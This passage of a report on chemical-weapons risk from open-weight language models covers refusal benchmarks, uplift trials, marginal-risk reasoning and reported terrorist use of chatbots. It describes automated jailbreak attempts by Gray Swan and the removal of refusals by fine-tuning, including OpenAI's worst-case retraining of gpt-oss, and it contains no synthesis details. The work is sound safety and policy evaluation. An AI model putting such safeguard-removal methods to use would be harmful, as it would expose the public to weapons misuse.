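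For biology, by contrast, the company ran every model at its highest reasoning setting, allowed up to 65,536 tokens per reply, and repeated each test three times. Beam's chemistry score is therefore more likely than its biology scores to understate what the model can do. The company used the likelihood method for every model in the chemistry comparison, so Beam's rank is more informative than its score, although some models might gain more from reasoning than others.

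Other chemistry tests mainly measured whether Beam would help rather than how much it knew. In one, people wrote 100 conversations for each of 15 kinds of harm, mixing harmless and harmful requests. Beam declined or safely redirected 86.2% of the harmful chemical-weapons requests, compared with 85.1% for gpt-oss-120b, 85.3% for Muse Glimmer, Meta's model for single computers, and 48.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Twelve of the 13 models tested declined chemical requests more often than biological ones, though the two sets of requests may not have been equally blatant.

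Compressing Beam did not weaken its refusals. A four-bit version declined 87.8% of the harmful chemical requests. People with modest hardware usually run compressed models, so the result is mildly reassuring about users who download a model and make no other changes.

The security company Gray Swan then attacked Beam with an automated system that tried each of 50 chemistry scenarios up to 200 times. The scenarios covered explosives and illicit drugs as well as chemical weapons. An attempt counted as successful if Beam's reply earned more than about 70% of the points on a marking scheme for practical detail. Reflection AI reports that attempts rarely succeeded, and that fewer than half of the scenarios had any successful attempt.

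Both findings can be true of a model that a persistent attacker often breaks. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, 200 attempts would break a scenario at least once about 45% of the time (1 − 0.997²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45). An attacker who has the weights doesn't need 200 attempts, because fine-tuning can remove the refusals altogether.

### Counting the tests

The table counts the separate tests in each assessment. It leaves out general red-teaming that covered many kinds of harm together.

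| Kind of test | Code World Model, chemistry | Code World Model, biology | Beam, chemistry | Beam, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Designing and correcting experiments | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-step tasks with software tools | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Trial with human participants | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 10 | 3 | 10 |

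Meta's biology tests contain more than 3,200 questions, against 408 in chemistry. They also differ in kind from the chemistry tests. Some are private, which reduces the chance that a model saw the answers in training. Others require the model to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, and several come with scores from human experts. Code World Model scored about the same as the experts on three tests, covering molecular biology, virology and human pathogens, but below them on correcting protocols and working with genetic sequences. Neither company reports equivalent tests for chemistry, such as finding the error in a procedure for making aspirin or planning a route to a harmless drug, although public tests of synthesis planning exist.

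Biology testing has included a human trial, though it was too small to establish much. Reflection AI recruited 20 people without a scientific education and gave them five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten could use only Beam, and the other ten could use only Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans, but nobody carried them out in a laboratory.

Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero. The average was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one Kimi user's score of 56 accounted for about 85% of that group's total. The company concludes that neither model gives a novice material help. The results point that way, but one non-zero score among the ten Beam users is compatible with a true rate of non-zero scores anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The trial also had no group using only a search engine, so it measured the marginal risk of a new model over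 an existing one but did not measure uplift.

### The marginal-risk argument

Both companies argue for release in much the same way. Someone looking for chemical help can already download many capable models. If a new model offers no more help than the best of these, that person gains nothing by switching to it, and the release leaves the danger where it was. Let H be the most help that existing models and sources provide and h the help that the new model provides. Then:

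added help = max(0, h − H)

Neither Meta nor Reflection AI can directly measure how much its model would help, so each uses test scores instead. Meta's Code World Model scored 12 points below the best model in its comparison, and Reflection AI's Beam scored 16 points below the best in its own. Both models' estimated added help in chemistry is therefore zero, and the gaps are too large to be due to sampling error. Meta concludes that releasing Code World Model is unlikely to meaningfully increase chemical and biological risk, which it rates as "moderate". Reflection AI rates Beam's chemical risk as "Limited".

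Developers also cite the benefits of open release, which need only be modest to outweigh an added risk of zero. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) presents open release as essential to American technological leadership, economic growth and national security. Reflection AI emphasises that outsiders can inspect an open model, find its vulnerabilities and make it safer.

The formula works only if the scores track how much a model helps a user. A forced-choice test of recall may rank two models correctly on factual knowledge but miss a large difference in planning, and neither company tested planning in chemistry. H also depends on which models a particular user can run. Meta's comparison models have 117 billion parameters or more, and a person with one ordinary workstation cannot easily run them privately, so the fair comparison for that person is with other small models.

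Shanghai AI Lab's results from mid-2025 largely provide the comparison that Meta did not make. Mistral Small 3.1, Qwen-3-32B with reasoning and QwQ-32B all scored between 65% and 70% on WMDP-Chem, and they wrote out their answers, as Code World Model did. Code World Model's score of 64.6% is no higher than theirs, so Meta's conclusion about recall also holds for workstation users.

The same check is harder for gpt-oss-20b and the current small Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models, because they seem to have no published 2026 scores. Without those scores, a marginal-risk claim about these models lacks its main chemical evidence, although a missing score is not a sign of danger. The gap also weakens the next developer's claim, because nobody can say exactly what H is for a workstation.

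The formula also assumes that a user would rely on only one model, when they could consult several. If two models each answer 65% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, at least one would be right about 88% of the time (1 − 0.35² ≈ 0.88). The true gain would be smaller, because models tend to miss the same hard questions and a user without expertise could not tell which of two conflicting answers to believe. A new model that is no better than the old ones could still help a little as a second opinion.

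### Does each release raise the bar for the next?

One objection to assessing marginal risk is that the baseline moves. Each released model becomes part of the baseline for the next, which may be equally capable or slightly better. A series of small steps, none of them alarming, could lead to a level of capability that nobody would have accepted in a single release.

If the rule were applied strictly, no new open model could exceed the best existing one, so the best score would never rise. The score can drift upward because the rule tolerates differences too small to detect. For two models scoring around 65% on WMDP-Chem, a difference of up to about 6 points could be due to chance, so a developer whose model scored 6 points higher than an existing one could truthfully report no detectable increase. Starting at 65%, two such releases would raise the best open score to 77%.

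Reflection AI's biology results are an example of tolerance in practice. On a 100-question test about work with human pathogens, Beam scored 61.0%, the highest of 13 models and 0.3 points above GLM-5.2. The company judged Beam's overall contribution to biological risk immaterial. That is reasonable for one model, because a 0.3-point difference on a 100-question test is negligible, but later developers can now use 61% as the baseline for judging their own models.

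Defenders of marginal risk can reply that older models remain available whatever the next developer decides, so withholding a model that adds no risk gives up its benefits and protects nobody. On this view, a developer who releases a model clearly riskier than those already available is responsible for the increase and cannot use the marginal-risk argument.

The reply is convincing for Code World Model and Beam in chemistry, where both fell well short of the leading models. Meta's comparison group may have been stricter than necessary. All three models in it date from 2025, and Meta consulted the report's web sources in September 2025, so H had probably risen by the report's date in May 2026. The reply is less convincing for models near the top of the field. Several developers can each make a defensible decision and together still raise the total risk, and a marginal assessment does not attribute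 that increase to any of them.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and the context of use, and it rejects precedent as a reason for release. The argument that others have already released similar models is a form of precedent, although marginal-risk assessments at least require evidence for it. A developer could also keep the comparison with existing models and add a fixed baseline, such as what people achieve with a search engine and no model. Measuring each release against the same baseline would reveal gradual drift.

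### Why "Limited" and a warning can both fit the same score

Reflection AI rated Beam "Limited", which means that it causes no material shift in the balance between attackers and defenders and no material growth in threats compared with similar open-weight models. This rating seems to contradict Shanghai AI Lab's "yellow line", an early-warning threshold based on two human experts' score of 43.3% on WMDP-Chem, which Beam exceeded by 19 points.

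Part of the explanation is that the two standards compare a model with different things. The Shanghai laboratory measures a model's capability against a fixed level based partly on human experts, and gives a warning if the model crosses it, even if many other models already have. Reflection AI assesses what a model's release would change, so it compares the model with those available at the time. A model can therefore contain a great deal of knowledge about hazardous chemistry and still be rated "Limited" if its competitors contain as much.

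A model is on the safe side of the yellow line if its three error rates and two refusal rates average at least 51.3%, so its WMDP-Chem result alone cannot determine which side it is on. Beam had a 37.6% error rate on WMDP-Chem and refused 86% of harmful requests in its developer's own test. If it refused the same share in both of the laboratory's sets of harmful requests, it would need error rates averaging only about 24% on the other two knowledge tests to be on the safe side. The best model in mid-2025 got more than half of the questions wrong on one of those two tests, so Beam as released would probably meet the threshold.

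If a user trained every refusal out of Beam, its score would fall below the yellow line. It could not exceed (37.6 + 100 + 100 + 0 + 0)/5 = 47.5%, even if Beam got every answer wrong on the other two knowledge tests. The same would be true of nearly any open model, because a model that never refuses would need an average accuracy below about 15% on the three knowledge tests to stay on the safe side, and random guessing gets 25% on WMDP-Chem. Whether a modified open model falls below the line therefore depends very little on how much chemistry it knows.

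Reflection AI states that Beam's chemical knowledge remains at the level of general, publicly available science. WMDP-Chem leaves out the most sensitive material so that its questions could be published, so no score on it can show whether a model's knowledge goes beyond public science. The "limited" rating is fair as a comparison with other open models on this test, but the evidence supports little more than that.

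### What government evaluators have tested

Governments could fill some of these gaps because they can write secret questions and consult weapons specialists. In the United States, this work falls to a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026. The centre will concentrate on demonstrable risks "such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, whose title is the centre's new name.

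CAISI's published work on leading open models has so far covered cybersecurity and biology more than chemistry. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the model's ability in cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics, its resistance to hijacking, and its refusals of malicious cyber and sensitive biological requests. The assessment does not test chemical-weapons knowledge or include a set of harmful chemical requests. Chemistry appears only as one subject in two general science tests, on which GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and 91.4%.

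CAISI notes that anyone who hosts the open-weight model can get around its safeguards, however robust they are, and treats its refusal-test results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. It did not test versions with the refusals removed. The assessment is dated three weeks after Z.ai published the weights, so it could inform users and other governments but not the decision to release.

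*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a few days before the planned release of the model's weights. UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of cyber tests because of the way they had to host the model. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Far less has been published about what an open model can do in a chain of chemical tasks.

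GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both open models, had the second- and third-highest scores in Reflection AI's comparison on WMDP-Chem, the only public measure of hazardous chemistry knowledge. The published government assessments of the two models did not include tests of this knowledge. The governments may have run chemical tests and chosen not to publish them, which would be an understandable precaution.

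Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has private chemistry questions, but its published comparison of open and closed models covers cybersecurity. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because they were candidates for the most capable open-weight models in cybersecurity when they were released. Testing the leading models is sensible when time is limited, but small models are rarely among them. In chemistry, this approach could miss small models with specialised training in synthesis planning.

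Official guidance mostly groups chemistry with biology. NIST's draft guidance on managing misuse risk covers chemical and biological misuse in one appendix and cyber misuse in another. A combined category makes it easy for a developer to report many biology tests and a single chemistry test under one heading, as Meta did. None of these chemistry tests measured uplift. NIST is taking comments on draft practices for evaluating uplift until 22 February 2027.

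## Human trials, past attacks and reported misuse

The most direct way to test whether a language model helps people is to compare people who have one with people who don't. Two published trials report separate results for planning a chemical attack, and neither found a significant improvement in the science of the plans. Meta ran the first in 2024 with two large open-weight models, and Amazon ran the second with a closed model. No published trial seems to have tested a small open-weight model in chemistry, or had volunteers use any model for chemical bench work. Some trials may be secret. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence about biological weapons, including safety assessments, stays confidential to prevent misuse.

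### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial is designed like a drug trial. The organisers recruit people with similar backgrounds, randomly assign them to groups and give everyone the same task. One group can use a model and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. Experts then score the work without knowing which group it came from.

uplift = average score with the model − average score without it

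Human trials need a control group. In a 2023 classroom exercise, Soice and colleagues showed that chatbots could give non-scientists worrying biological information, but they had no control group, so they couldn't tell whether a search engine would have done as well.

The result can also be negative, because a confident wrong answer may set a beginner back. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

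*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, lists several ways a trial can go wrong. Volunteers with no incentive may not try as hard as a real attacker. Participants who know each other may share answers. People in the control group may use a chatbot anyway, especially if there is a bonus for good work, which makes the model being tested look less useful than it is. If a model raises scores by 10 points and a fifth of the control group secretly uses it, the measured gain falls to 8.

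The number of participants limits what a trial can detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. If scores on a 10-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, detecting a 2-point gain takes 16 people per group, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 64.

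Trials with a yes-or-no outcome need many more people than trials that score results on a scale. Suppose 10% of beginners can make a pure sample of aspirin with a search engine, and a model raises this to 20%. Detecting that difference takes about 200 people per group. If the model doubles the success rate from 1% to 2%, detecting the difference takes about 2,300 people per group. A trial of a very hard task can therefore miss a doubling of the success rate, which is one reason most trials score written plans on a scale.

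But a high score on a scale can hide a fatal error. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), which tested open models on chemical tasks, notes that one small mistake can compromise a whole procedure. A plan with 19 correct steps out of 20 might score 95% on a checklist and still be useless. Experts who judge the chance of success can allow for this if they notice the mistake.

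### Meta's trial with Llama 3

In Meta's trial, described in its technical report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack. Low-skill teams had no formal training, while moderate-skill teams had some training and practical experience in science or operations. All teams had internet access, and all but the control teams also had Llama 3, with either 70 billion or 405 billion parameters.

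Meta gave the model web search, code execution and a searchable collection of several hundred relevant papers. Experts scored each plan on four stages (acquiring the agent, producing it, turning it into a weapon and delivering it) and settled disagreements through a Delphi process, in which raters revise their scores after seeing the others'.

Meta found no significant uplift overall, in the chemical scenarios alone, or for either of the two models alone. It did not publish the number of teams or the size of the differences. It reports a power analysis showing that the sample was large enough, but each subgroup contains only some of the teams, so a sample large enough for the main comparison may have been too small for chemistry alone. A non-significant result could mean that the model made almost no difference, or a fair-sized one that the trial couldn't distinguish from chance.

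The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, also objects in *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* that, as far as it could tell, Meta tested only the version with its safety training intact. Researchers had already stripped the safeguards from Llama 2 for about $200. The criticism is fair for an open-weight model, because refusals may have held the teams back but would not stop a determined user.

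Even the smaller of the two models has twice as many parameters as a small model. But by mid-2025 the best small models had caught up with it on WMDP-Chem, although a different group tested them and let them reason before answering. In the trial, a model with roughly the same knowledge of hazardous chemistry as those small models, plus search tools, gave no detectable help, which is weak but relevant evidence about small models.

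### How Amazon's trial worked

The chemistry trial with the most published detail comes from Amazon and the security consultancy Nemesys Insights. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial but doesn't name the model. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) summarises an uplift study by the same consultancy on Nova 2.0 Lite, a closed model.

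The two accounts probably describe the same trial, because both report material uplift only in the radiological domain. But the first gives 527 participants and the second nearly 800. People whose plans were unusable, or the experts who did the scoring, may account for some of the difference.

The chemistry part had 137 participants. Each had passed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but none had finished a degree in one. Gupta and colleagues divided them into three groups:

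- 45 people wrote a plan with a search engine on the first day and revised it with the model on the second.
- 47 people wrote a plan with a search engine and did not come back.
- 45 people wrote a plan with the model from the start.

This design gives two measurements. *Generative uplift* compares the plans people wrote with the model against all the plans people wrote without it. *Revisionist uplift* compares the first group's revised plans with their originals. A model might be good at improving a draft but poor at helping someone start one, or the reverse.

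The first day lasted six hours and the second four. Everyone worked from the same scenario, which fixed the agent, the target and the budget. Facilitators removed phrases that would have revealed the use of a model. At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security then scored each plan, and another expert joined when the scores were far apart.

The experts rated each stage as if all earlier stages had succeeded. This keeps one bad stage from lowering every other score, and the separate ratings show where a model helps. But a plan can score reasonably well at each stage and still be very likely to fail, because the risks of failure accumulate. The experts therefore also rated each plan as a whole.

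Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as *material* only if the difference on a measure was both statistically significant and at least 10% of that measure's range (one point on the 11-point scales). Both conditions had to hold for both generative and revisionist uplift. With so many measures, some differences would look significant by chance. For example, 20 independent tests at the 5% level give at least one false positive 64% of the time. Gupta and colleagues therefore required stronger evidence from each test.

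### What the chemistry result shows

The model gave no material uplift in chemistry, and the technical scores showed no uplift. The operational scores, which cover matters such as avoiding the police, improved when people revised their plans with the model, and the gain was close to the threshold for material uplift.

That operational gain may not be due to the model. The people who revised their plans had four more hours to work on them, and no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement could come from a second day of thinking. The same flaw makes the technical result more convincing, because the science in the plans did not measurably improve even with both the model and the extra time.

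The trial could have missed a modest but real gain. A single comparison of 45 plans with 92 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation. With a correction for 20 tests, the difference has to be about 0.7 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. If the scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, that is 1.4 points, more than the one point that counted as material. But the same design found material uplift in the radiological domain with even smaller groups, so it could detect a large effect.

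The experts judged 69% of the samples of the model's teaching on chemical topics to be at expert level or better, against a threshold of 10%. But people who received this help did not write technically better plans than people with a search engine. Good instruction gives no uplift if the same information is easy to find, or if the user can't apply it.

Another of the trial's measures is much weaker. Gupta and colleagues counted a conversation as scientific instruction if the model's replies included at least one instructional term, such as "steps", and one scientific term, such as "gram". Such conversations occurred for 97.8% of the chemical plans. A bread recipe would also meet this definition, so the figure is weak evidence of how dangerous the help was.

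The last measure compares the experts' estimates with real attacks. Gupta and colleagues took their thresholds from POICN, a database of incidents involving CBRN materials and non-state groups. The table gives the average estimates for chemical plans that people made with the model.

| Outcome | Experts | Written with the model (%) | Revised with the model (%) | Threshold from past plots (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
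| Agent released as planned | Technical | 12 | 11 | 55 |
| Agent released as planned | Operational | 17 | 28 | 55 |
| 100 or more casualties | Technical | 12 | 11 | 3 |
| 100 or more casualties | Operational | 16 | 23 | 3 |

The plans fell far short of the first threshold and exceeded the second. Exceeding the second is poor evidence of danger. The table has no estimates for plans that people wrote without the model, so it can't show what the model contributed. The thresholds also come from all kinds of chemical plots, many of which presumably never aimed to hurt 100 people, while the trial's scenario required that aim.

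The technical experts considered mass casualties about as likely as release itself, which implies that nearly every release would cause them. In the database, about one release in 20 did. The trial's scenario was deliberately ambitious, which explains some of the difference, but the experts may also have overestimated the effects of a release. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the plans and that all such estimates are projections.

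### From Nova to a small open model

Nova 2.0 Lite scored 71% on WMDP-Chem, about the same as the small open model QwQ-32B (69.6%). If only recall mattered, the fact that Nova gave no technical uplift would suggest that a small open model with similar recall gives none either.

One reason for caution is that a model's recall is a poor guide to how well it holds a long conversation, corrects a user's misunderstanding or plans a synthesis. A small model is probably worse than Nova at these tasks unless someone has trained it for them.

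Safeguards could instead have made the trial understate how much a model can help. Krishna and colleagues take the chemical result as confirmation that Amazon's existing safety systems work, which implies that refusals or filters may have held participants back. A downloaded model has no such protection once a user has trained the refusals away. The high ratings for instruction suggest that the model answered many requests, but nobody has published the same comparison with the safeguards off.

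The third reason is the choice of participants. Amazon left out people with no scientific training, because they could hardly act on a model's advice, and people with a degree in the subject, because they already had much of the knowledge. Randomisation would spread skilled people across both groups, so including them shouldn't inflate the measured effect, although Gupta and colleagues argue that it would. Because the trial left them out, its results don't apply to a chemistry graduate, who could spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions.

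Gupta and colleagues also list a controlled trial that Anthropic ran in 2024 with 30 experts. It found no significant uplift, but it combined the CBRN domains and gave no separate result for chemistry.

### What biology trials add

Researchers have run many more trials in biology, and their results changed as models improved. At the end of 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that no trial with an internet control group had shown a significant increase in risk. In the best known trial, run by the research organisation RAND, 45 people in 15 teams planned a biological attack, and teams with a model produced no better plans than teams without one (p = 0.64). OpenAI's trial with 50 experts and 50 students found at most a mild gain, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

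Later trials with stronger models found larger effects on written and computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that beginners with a model were 4.2 times as accurate as beginners without one on computer-based biology tasks (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). The models did better still when working alone, so the beginners did not make full use of them. In a 2026 Anthropic trial, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on a planning task with a model and 0.37 with the internet alone, though none of the plans was fully workable.

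Laboratory trials have shown much weaker results. Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 beginners carry out tasks that simulate part of a virology workflow, using harmless materials. People with a language model did no better on the main measure. The estimated improvement across all tasks was 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could range from a moderate loss to more than a doubling. In another laboratory trial, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) saw a trend towards better results with models, but the trial had only ten participants.

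Reflection AI's trial of Beam, with ten people per group and no search-only control, adds little to this picture.

The contrast between written tests and lab work probably carries over to chemistry, because the reasons for it aren't specific to biology. A beginner may not know how to use the equipment or what to ask, and may not recognise a wrong answer. All three problems apply to someone trying to purify aspirin for the first time. Written scores, including every chemistry score published so far, are therefore likely to overstate what a beginner could do in a lab.

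The effect sizes don't carry over from biology to chemistry. Keeping cells alive for weeks takes different skills from running a reaction, and these trials used large, hosted models that generally know more biology than chemistry. The starting point also differs. In the figures that Gupta and colleagues take from POICN, 214 of 387 chemical plots (55%) led to the use of an agent, compared with 23 of 89 biological plots (26%). If people already get further in chemistry without help, some may have less to gain from a model, but a small gain could also do more damage because more people are close to succeeding.

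In Anthropic's biology trial, people with doctorates gained a good deal. The two chemistry trials with published designs concentrated on people with little or moderate training, and there is no published chemistry result for highly trained people, who might gain most.

### Is tacit knowledge the main barrier?

Many people who doubt that language models are dangerous argue that making a weapon depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that words can't convey, and that a model can only supply words. If they are right, a small model's knowledge of chemistry hardly matters, and written tests deserve less weight.

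Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, is the usual evidence that chemical weapons are hard to make and use effectively. In the early 1990s the group had university-trained scientists, plenty of money and its own production site, nearly all of which a lone beginner with a laptop would lack. It made a nerve agent and used it in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The second attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, but it fell well short of what the group had hoped for because the agent was impure and the means of release were crude.

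The same history can support the opposite conclusion. Aum's chemists had not worked in a state weapons programme and did not need a veteran of one to supervise them. They learned enough through trial and error to kill people. A lack of practical skill also does not explain everything that went wrong. The group was in a hurry in 1995 because it expected a police raid, and delivering an agent is a different problem from making it. Its biological programme had many of the same advantages but is not known to have killed anyone, which suggests that the practical barrier was lower in chemistry, at least for a group with Aum's resources.

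In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute the tacit-knowledge argument with another case. A Norwegian ultranationalist who worked alone and was not a trained chemist carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb that killed eight people in Oslo in 2011. Brent and McKelvey conclude that success in such a project depends on elements that can be put into words, and that a language model can therefore supply them. As support, they present conversations in which three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, gave what Brent and McKelvey judged to be accurate guidance on a difficult virology procedure.

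The case refutes a strong version of the claim, that nobody learns dangerous chemistry without a teacher in the room. But it is one case, and people remember it because he succeeded. Most people who tried something similar and gave up left no record, so his success is weak evidence of how often a determined person would manage it. Success with an explosive also doesn't show that the same person could make a chemical warfare agent.

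It is also unclear whether he acquired tacit knowledge or didn't need it. He spent months on the project, with money, privacy and a place to work. Repeating a procedure until it works builds practical skill, and written instructions only make that practice possible. If he acquired tacit knowledge this way, the barrier is real but consists largely of time and persistence. A model could save some of that time by explaining failures, but the person would still have to practise.

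The case also weakens the argument for alarm about models, because he had no chatbot. If written sources were enough in 2011, the knowledge was already available, and a small model in 2026 can add to the risk only by making that knowledge quicker or easier to use. Brent and McKelvey can answer that such people are rare because the work is hard, and that sustained help from a model might make success possible for many who would otherwise have stopped. The trials are the only evidence that addresses this directly, and in chemistry they have covered only a few hours of writing.

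Brent and McKelvey's conversations show that models can produce accurate text about a procedure, as judged by two people able to recognise it. They likewise don't show that a beginner would have asked the same questions or succeeded in the laboratory afterwards. Hong and colleagues came much closer to testing this and found no clear benefit.

Li and colleagues, who created WMDP, respond to a related objection, that access to materials and equipment is the true bottleneck. Writing about biology, they argue that automation and outsourcing may remove that bottleneck, that some knowledge helps people get around it, and that knowledge of worse threats raises the expected harm even if the bottleneck remains. The first two arguments also apply to chemistry, although remote laboratories can refuse a job. The third fails if the chance of overcoming the other obstacles is close to zero.

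More than half of the plots in the POICN data got as far as using a chemical, which suggests that making or obtaining one was not the main obstacle. Only 11 of the 214 that used an agent, about 5%, caused 100 or more casualties. The figures leave out vague plots with little sign of real intent, which raises the share that reached use. They also don't separate people who made a substance from people who bought or stole one and so needed no synthesis. A lack of chemical knowledge therefore often wasn't the obstacle to small attacks. Very few plots led to large attacks, and difficulty with synthesis is only one of several possible reasons.

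Tacit knowledge looks like a serious barrier, but not a sufficient reason to ignore the information models can provide. A group with trained chemists can acquire that knowledge over time. A small model helps beginners least, because they can't tell its good advice from its bad, and may help more when someone has enough training to catch its errors.

### Chatbots in reported plots

Police and press reports show that people planning violence already use chatbots. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (October 2026) lists at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Most of the cases with public details concern guns or explosives, and where the chatbot is identified, it is a hosted service.

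*AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that the monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism found that a group aligned with Al Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in Delhi in November 2025. *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (Conway Daily Sun, 2026) covers a "doomsday prepper" whose bomb-making led to the evacuation of 80 properties, but leaves open what part the chatbot played.

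The most detailed account comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The former members described using AI for weapons, tactics, security and reviews of past missions. MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), from an intelligence-sharing centre in Maryland, lists ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek among the chatbots used. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but people can also use its hosted chatbot, so its inclusion doesn't show that anyone ran a model locally.

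Juelich concludes that the group's use of AI remains conventional, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. But some former members said that the group had once considered mass-casualty weapons, and Juelich takes this as a warning that terrorists may seek AI's help with chemical and biological weapons. The interviews also include a case in which one faction used AI to learn how to jump trenches on motorcycles, as in a film, and 18 fighters died in training.

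Poisoning cases are closer to chemistry, though not to chemical warfare. Hot 101.9's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026) covers a lawsuit by a man in Charlotte, North Carolina, who alleges that ChatGPT gave his estranged wife step-by-step details for poisoning him. This is one side's claim, and poisoning one person may need no chemistry beyond what is in a library.

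These cases show that people asked a chatbot, and sometimes that it answered, but they don't measure uplift because they don't show what those people would have done with a search engine. According to the German broadcaster DW, Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests drawn from real terrorist use, and 32% of the requests produced what the group considered usable information. The test also doesn't show how many of those requests a search engine would have answered just as well.

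Discussing a planned attack with a hosted chatbot can also lead to arrest. In August 2026, ChatGPT's safety system raised an alarm about a man in Brazil who was allegedly planning to kill his eight-year-old son, and police arrested him (Barić, 2026, *ChatGPT spriječio ubojstvo dječaka (8), uzbuna stigla do FBI-ja, uhićen 36-godišnji poljoprivrednik*). *ChatGPT'ye öyle şeyler yazdı ki, FBI devreye girdi!* (Uçar, 2026), apparently about the same case, says the man had discussed his plans with the chatbot for two months before OpenAI informed the FBI. In October, Sydney police charged a man who had allegedly used Claude to discuss a shooting at a childcare centre, after Interpol flagged the chats (Singh, 2026, *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans*).

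A plotter who asks a hosted model for help risks exposure, and the trials don't measure that risk. Gupta and colleagues had experts estimate whether the police would stop each plan, but the participants were in no danger of being reported for their questions. A careful plotter may prefer a small local model to a hosted one, even if it knows less chemistry, because nobody else sees the conversation.

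### Why local use rarely appears in the record

No publicly reported plot seems to be a clear case of someone using a locally run model for chemical or explosives work. Such use may be rare, since most people use hosted chatbots. But the developer of a local model has no usage logs from which to report misuse, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that such use is rare.

Suppose ten plotters used hosted models and ten used local ones. If investigators found evidence of chatbot use in 80% of the first group and 10% of the second, the public record would show eight hosted cases and one local case, although the true numbers were equal. These rates are invented, but a large difference between them is realistic. With a local model, investigators have to suspect the person for a reason other than the chats, seize the computer, and find conversations that the software may never have saved.

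Finding a local model would prove little, since downloading one is legal and common. Investigators would also have to think to look for it, and news reports tend to mention a chatbot by brand or not at all. Forensic reports that recorded whether a seized computer held a language model, and whether any conversations survived, would give a better estimate of misuse than press coverage. Until such records exist, the physical side of a plot is easier to notice, because running a model locally hides a person's questions but not the purchases, the deliveries or an accident.

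## Why chemistry is tested less than biology and cyber

Published tests of dangerous AI capabilities cover biology and cybersecurity much more thoroughly than chemistry. Meta ran ten biology tests and one chemistry test on Code World Model, and research on malicious fine-tuning and on removing dangerous knowledge has a similar gap. Only some of the reasons for this gap justify testing chemistry less.

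### How far the imbalance extends

OpenAI's study of worst-case misuse of its open model gpt-oss did not test chemical risk. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They retrained gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly 0% while preserving its scores on general tests such as GPQA. They also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

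Eight tests, four of them from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, measured the retrained model's biological ability. Competition problems and five simulated networks measured its hacking ability. The model did about as well as o3, a closed OpenAI model, on SecureBio's tests, but worse on three of the other four biology tests. It also fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

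The study trained the model on chemistry without measuring the effect on chemical risk. The "biology" training mix included the WMDP-Chem questions and multiple-choice sets on naming organic molecules and predicting reactions. WMDP-Chem is no longer a fair test of that model, because the model was trained on its questions.

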